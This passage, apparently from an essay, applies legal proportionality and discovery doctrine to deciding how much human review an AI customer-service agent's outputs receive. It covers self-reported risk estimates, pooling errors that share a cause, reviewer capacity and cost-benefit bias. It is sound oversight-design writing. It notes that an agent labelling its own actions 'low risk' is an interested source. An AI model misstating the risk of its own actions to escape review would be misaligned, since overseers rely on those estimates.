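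Boeglin (2026), in *Aligning Artificial Intelligence to the Law*, adds that judges and legislators have tested and revised legal doctrines over centuries of disputes. Unlike philosophers, who can leave a dilemma unresolved, judges eventually have to decide it. Caputo (2025), in *Alignment as Jurisprudence*, compares AI models to judges because both use patterns from past examples to deal with new situations and need guidance when those patterns allow more than one answer.

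These papers concern how an AI system should behave, and the argument is weaker for deciding how much of its work people should check. Unlike a legislature, a retailer that copies the six discovery factors into a spreadsheet does not answer to voters for the rules it adopts. Proportionality's long history in discovery is also weak evidence that it works, because judges neglected it for decades. Kolt and colleagues present legal alignment as a minimum standard and deny that it is a "catch-all solution".

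The legal practice of giving reasons may transfer better. According to Kolt and colleagues, giving reasons partly makes up for the public's limited ability to watch officials decide. The online retailer could publish its reasons for leaving most routine replies unchecked. A customer or an auditor could challenge those reasons without reading thousands of replies.

### Nobody argues the other side

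American courts rely on self-interest to bring out the facts. *Producing Procedural Inequality Through the Empirical Turn* points out that the system encourages each party to use the rules for its own advantage. In the age-discrimination case, each side's lawyers have a reason to tell the judge what the other side leaves out. But when the retailer's agent gives a customer the wrong return deadline, the customer probably believes it, and nobody tells a reviewer about the error.

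The best reply is that opponents help judges less than this suggests. Gelbach and Kobayashi (2016) explain in *The Law and Economics of Proportionality in Discovery* that the party answering a request knows its own costs best and may have reason to misreport them. Its lawyers must also decide whether a vague request covers a document that would help the other side. Judges therefore need ways to check what the parties tell them, such as the test sample that cut Oxbow's cost estimate by 43%. An AI oversight team can use samples the same way.

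Still, a judge hears somebody challenge each side's account, and the retailer would have to arrange that. Several people or systems could do it:

- **The affected customer** has the strongest motive, but can object only to a harm they notice.
- **A second AI model** could read every reply and argue that some deserve a closer look. It would be cheap, but a model with similar training may miss the same errors.
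- **An employee who handles complaints** knows what goes wrong for customers, but answers to the same managers as the reviewers.
- **An outside auditor** is more independent, but depends on the retailer for records.

The second model could suggest cases and the complaints employee could choose among them, directing 60 of the retailer's 600 daily minutes of review. Spending that hour on refunds would avoid $280 of expected loss, so the arrangement is worth keeping if the employee's choices usually avoid more. The retailer should count losses avoided rather than errors found, or the employee will look for trivial mistakes.

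### Nobody states the stakes

According to Gelbach and Kobayashi, when a plaintiff wants only money, the amount in controversy is the factor a judge can measure most objectively. A team overseeing an AI instead needs an estimate of the loss an output could cause, and sometimes that estimate comes from the system under review, as when an agent labels its own action "low risk".

But the figure in a lawsuit also comes from an interested party, and many of Utah's plaintiffs apparently inflated theirs to get more discovery. Even an honest figure doesn't settle how much is at stake. In an example from Gelbach and Kobayashi, a plaintiff claims $100,000 and thinks she has a 50% chance of winning, while the defendant puts her chance at 10%, so the plaintiff expects to win $50,000 on average and the defendant expects to lose $10,000. A judge who hears from both at least has a range for the stakes.

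The retailer can create a range by getting a second estimate from a source with different incentives, such as software that counts the customers, payments and records an action affects. If the two estimates are far apart, a person should review the action.

The team can also correct the agent's estimates by comparing them with actual losses. If the agent estimated the losses from 200 wrong replies at $1,000 and they came to $4,000, the team could multiply its future estimates for replies by four. This won't work as well for database changes, because bad ones are rare and a single disaster can outweigh all the others. For those, the team should set the tier by the worst plausible loss and ignore the agent's estimate.

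### One mistake, a million times

If a judge wrongly refuses a request for documents, judges in other cases do not automatically make the same mistake, whereas copies of one AI model often make the same mistakes.

Suppose 20 retailers, each with 600 minutes of review a day, use the same customer-service agent. Together they receive a million questions a year about return postage. After an update, the agent wrongly tells all of these customers that they cannot reclaim their postage. Each customer loses $5, for a total of $5 million a year.

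Reviewers who considered one reply at a time would never have a reason to check it, however high its risk score. A one-minute check that catches 80% of errors avoids at most $4 of loss, even if the reply is certain to be wrong, while the same minute is worth $4.67 when spent on refunds.

Pooling solves this by treating outputs with a shared cause as one item. Here, the item is the agent's interpretation of the postage rule. Before the update goes live, someone could spend half an hour asking the agent about postage and comparing its answers with the policy. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the agent has misread the rule and the half-hour check has a 60% chance of catching it:

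| What the reviewer checks | Loss if it is wrong | Minutes | Benefit per minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reply about postage | $5 | 1 | $0.04 |
| The interpretation behind one retailer's 50,000 replies | $250,000 | 30 | $50 |
| The interpretation behind all 1 million replies | $5 million | 30 | $1,000 |

The replies belong in the lowest tier when judged one at a time, but when pooled across the retailers they rank well above database changes, which are worth $80 a minute. They would still rank higher if the chance of a misreading were only one in 1,000.

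Courts can also pool small claims, through class actions, but only if the claims have enough in common. An oversight team needs a similar condition for pooling an agent's outputs. All of them share one cause, the model, so pooling on that basis would put everything in the top tier. A practical test is whether one correction would fix every output in the pool. A new sentence in the agent's instructions could fix all the postage replies without affecting its refund decisions, so the two belong in separate pools. To apply this test, the team needs software that records which model version, instructions and policies the agent used for each output.

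Shared causes also make losses less predictable. If 1% of the million replies were wrong for unrelated reasons, the loss would be close to $50,000 every year. A 1% chance of misreading the rule has the same average cost, but the loss would be either zero or $5 million.

A sample with no errors is also less reassuring, because the rule of three assumes that the checks are independent. If 300 sampled replies depend on the same ten policies, the team has tested ten interpretations about 30 times each and learned almost nothing about an eleventh policy that takes effect next week.

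But repetition also makes an error easier to find. After the faulty update, about one in seven of each retailer's replies is wrong. If reviewers who know the postage rule notice 80% of the wrong replies they read, 30 random checks have a 97% chance of exposing the problem on the first day, after which one correction stops it everywhere.

### When AI output outgrows the reviewers

*Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026) examines what happens when anyone can use AI to send more work to human reviewers. In December 2025, the Japan Patent Office received 82,188 applications, about 2.7 times as many as the month before, and the trade press linked the surge to AI-assisted drafting.

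Naito defines reviewers' load as the number of submissions multiplied by the time each one takes. If load grows by a fixed percentage each year and an institution adds the same number of reviewers each year, load eventually exceeds capacity. With a fixed number of reviewers, the time until this happens is

years left = ln(capacity ÷ load) ÷ ln(1 + growth rate).

The first retailer's three reviewers spend 900 of their combined 1,080 minutes a day checking refunds and database changes. If this work grows by 30% a year, it will fill all their time in about eight months. A fourth reviewer would add another 13 months, and a fifth only ten more. At 15% growth, the original three would have about 16 months.

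Naito therefore proposes limiting the work that reaches reviewers. An institution would cap reviewers' total time, for example at 100 hours a week, and limit how many items each verified person can submit. It would also score submissions by features that software can count, such as the claims and pages in a patent application. Anyone who exceeded the limits would have to wait under identity checks, with longer waits for more demanding submissions. In Naito's example, a submission that scored eight times the threshold would require a 16-hour wait. Naito includes this kind of waiting only to show that a mechanism could meet the design's requirements, and does not recommend it.

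Naito then applies a version of the European proportionality test to the design:

- **Legitimate aim and suitability:** The aim is to preserve real scrutiny, and the cap serves it by limiting reviewers' load.
- **Necessity:** Rich submitters could simply pay a fee, and screening by content would either use up reviewers' time or rely on software that makes mistakes. But where a limit on the number of submissions is enough, the waiting is unnecessary.
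- **Balancing:** Waiting times rise with the load a submission creates, but they could still be excessive for someone with a good reason to submit a complex application. Naito would therefore set a maximum wait and make exceptions for hardship. If that left too much work, the institution should use quotas or a lottery.

The necessity argument depends on Naito's requirement that people spend their own time. Someone who thought it acceptable for the rich to buy more review could consider a fee the milder measure. Naito also admits that nobody has estimated whether the benefits outweigh the burdens. The benefits include protecting people, such as patients, who never appear before the institution but suffer if its reviewers miss an error.

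In simulations, the design delayed overload by a median of three years compared with only adding review capacity. This advantage disappeared in most runs if submitters learned to evade the score within about six years. Naito assumed the growth rates and did not calibrate the model to any real institution. Even with the design in place, half of the demand exceeded capacity by the tenth year in the median run. The cap keeps this excess in a visible queue instead of letting the quality of review decline unnoticed.

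Naito's analysis leaves out organisations like the retailer, which can slow down their own agents. The proposal would become more relevant if customers' AI assistants started filing refund claims in bulk.

Courts can limit the length of briefs and require persistent abusers to get permission before suing. Naito notes that a general cap on lawsuits would be much harder to justify, because people have a right to go to court. An AI agent has no right to have its outputs reviewed or used, so the retailer can restrict it in ways a court could not restrict people. The retailer should not apply the same cap to customers who contest a refusal.

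### Costs are easier to count than benefits

Some legal scholars object to proportionality even in court. Burbank (2015), in *Proportionality and the Social Benefits of Discovery*, warned that judges might give more weight to costs than to benefits, and to private interests than to public ones. People tend to focus on whoever is present and whatever has been quantified. In the age-discrimination case, the company's lawyer is in the courtroom with an estimate of the search costs. Other workers, whom the company might treat better if it feared exposure, are absent, and nobody has estimated what they would gain.

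Gelbach and Kobayashi show how a judge could miss such a benefit. In their example, a search would cost a construction company $30,000 and be worth $25,000 to an injured plaintiff, so a judge who considers only these two parties blocks it. But before the accident, the company could have spent $40,000 on precautions to prevent a $100,000 injury. If it expects judges to block such searches, it estimates that an injury would cost it $25,000 and skips the precautions. It would take them if it expected to pay for the search, because its estimate would rise to $60,000.

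Gelbach and Kobayashi call the example contrived. Most of the extra $35,000 is the cost of the search, so a fine of the same size would deter the company equally well. The example shows that judges can overlook a public benefit, but more discovery may not be the best way to get it.

Critical procedure scholars study how court rules affect people with less power. In her survey of this work, Pettit-Toledo describes a fear that large companies would use proportionality to avoid handing over documents that only they hold. Another concern is that judges would give too much weight to the money in dispute, because the rule does not rank its six factors. She replies that the rule can also correct an imbalance of power if judges use all the factors, including each side's resources and access to information.

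Stancil (2018), in *Discovery and the Social Benefits of Private Litigation*, answers the critics more directly, arguing that the public benefits of discovery are so hard to measure that nobody can tell how much discovery would be best. Plaintiffs also pursue their own interests, so the amount they want would match what society needs only by accident. Burbank and Stancil can both be right, because a judge may know that an estimate of the benefits is probably too low without knowing by how much. This is a reason to hesitate before refusing a search, but not a reason to allow every search.

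A company that sets its own oversight budget is more tempted than a judge to review too little, because it pays for the review and may not bear the losses. In the postage example, the company's accounts show the $20 in wages for the half-hour check but not the expected benefit of $30,000, which goes to customers. If the agent misreads the rule, the retailers keep the $5 million. Harms such as humiliation, which Mashaw feared a calculation would leave out, are even easier to ignore.

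The check also benefits other companies. A retailer that counted only its own customers' losses would value the check at $50 a minute instead of $1,000. If it found the error, it would have little reason to tell the other 19 retailers, so they might repeat the work or assume that someone else had done it. The agent's developer is better placed to do the check once and share the result.

The retailer could reduce its bias by asking someone outside the team that pays for review to estimate customers' losses. That person should also list the harms that have no price, so that managers at least see them. But Stancil's warning about plaintiffs applies too, because an employee whose job is to find errors will probably ask for more review than is worthwhile. When that employee and the paying team disagree, someone who neither pays for the reviews nor earns credit for finding errors should decide.
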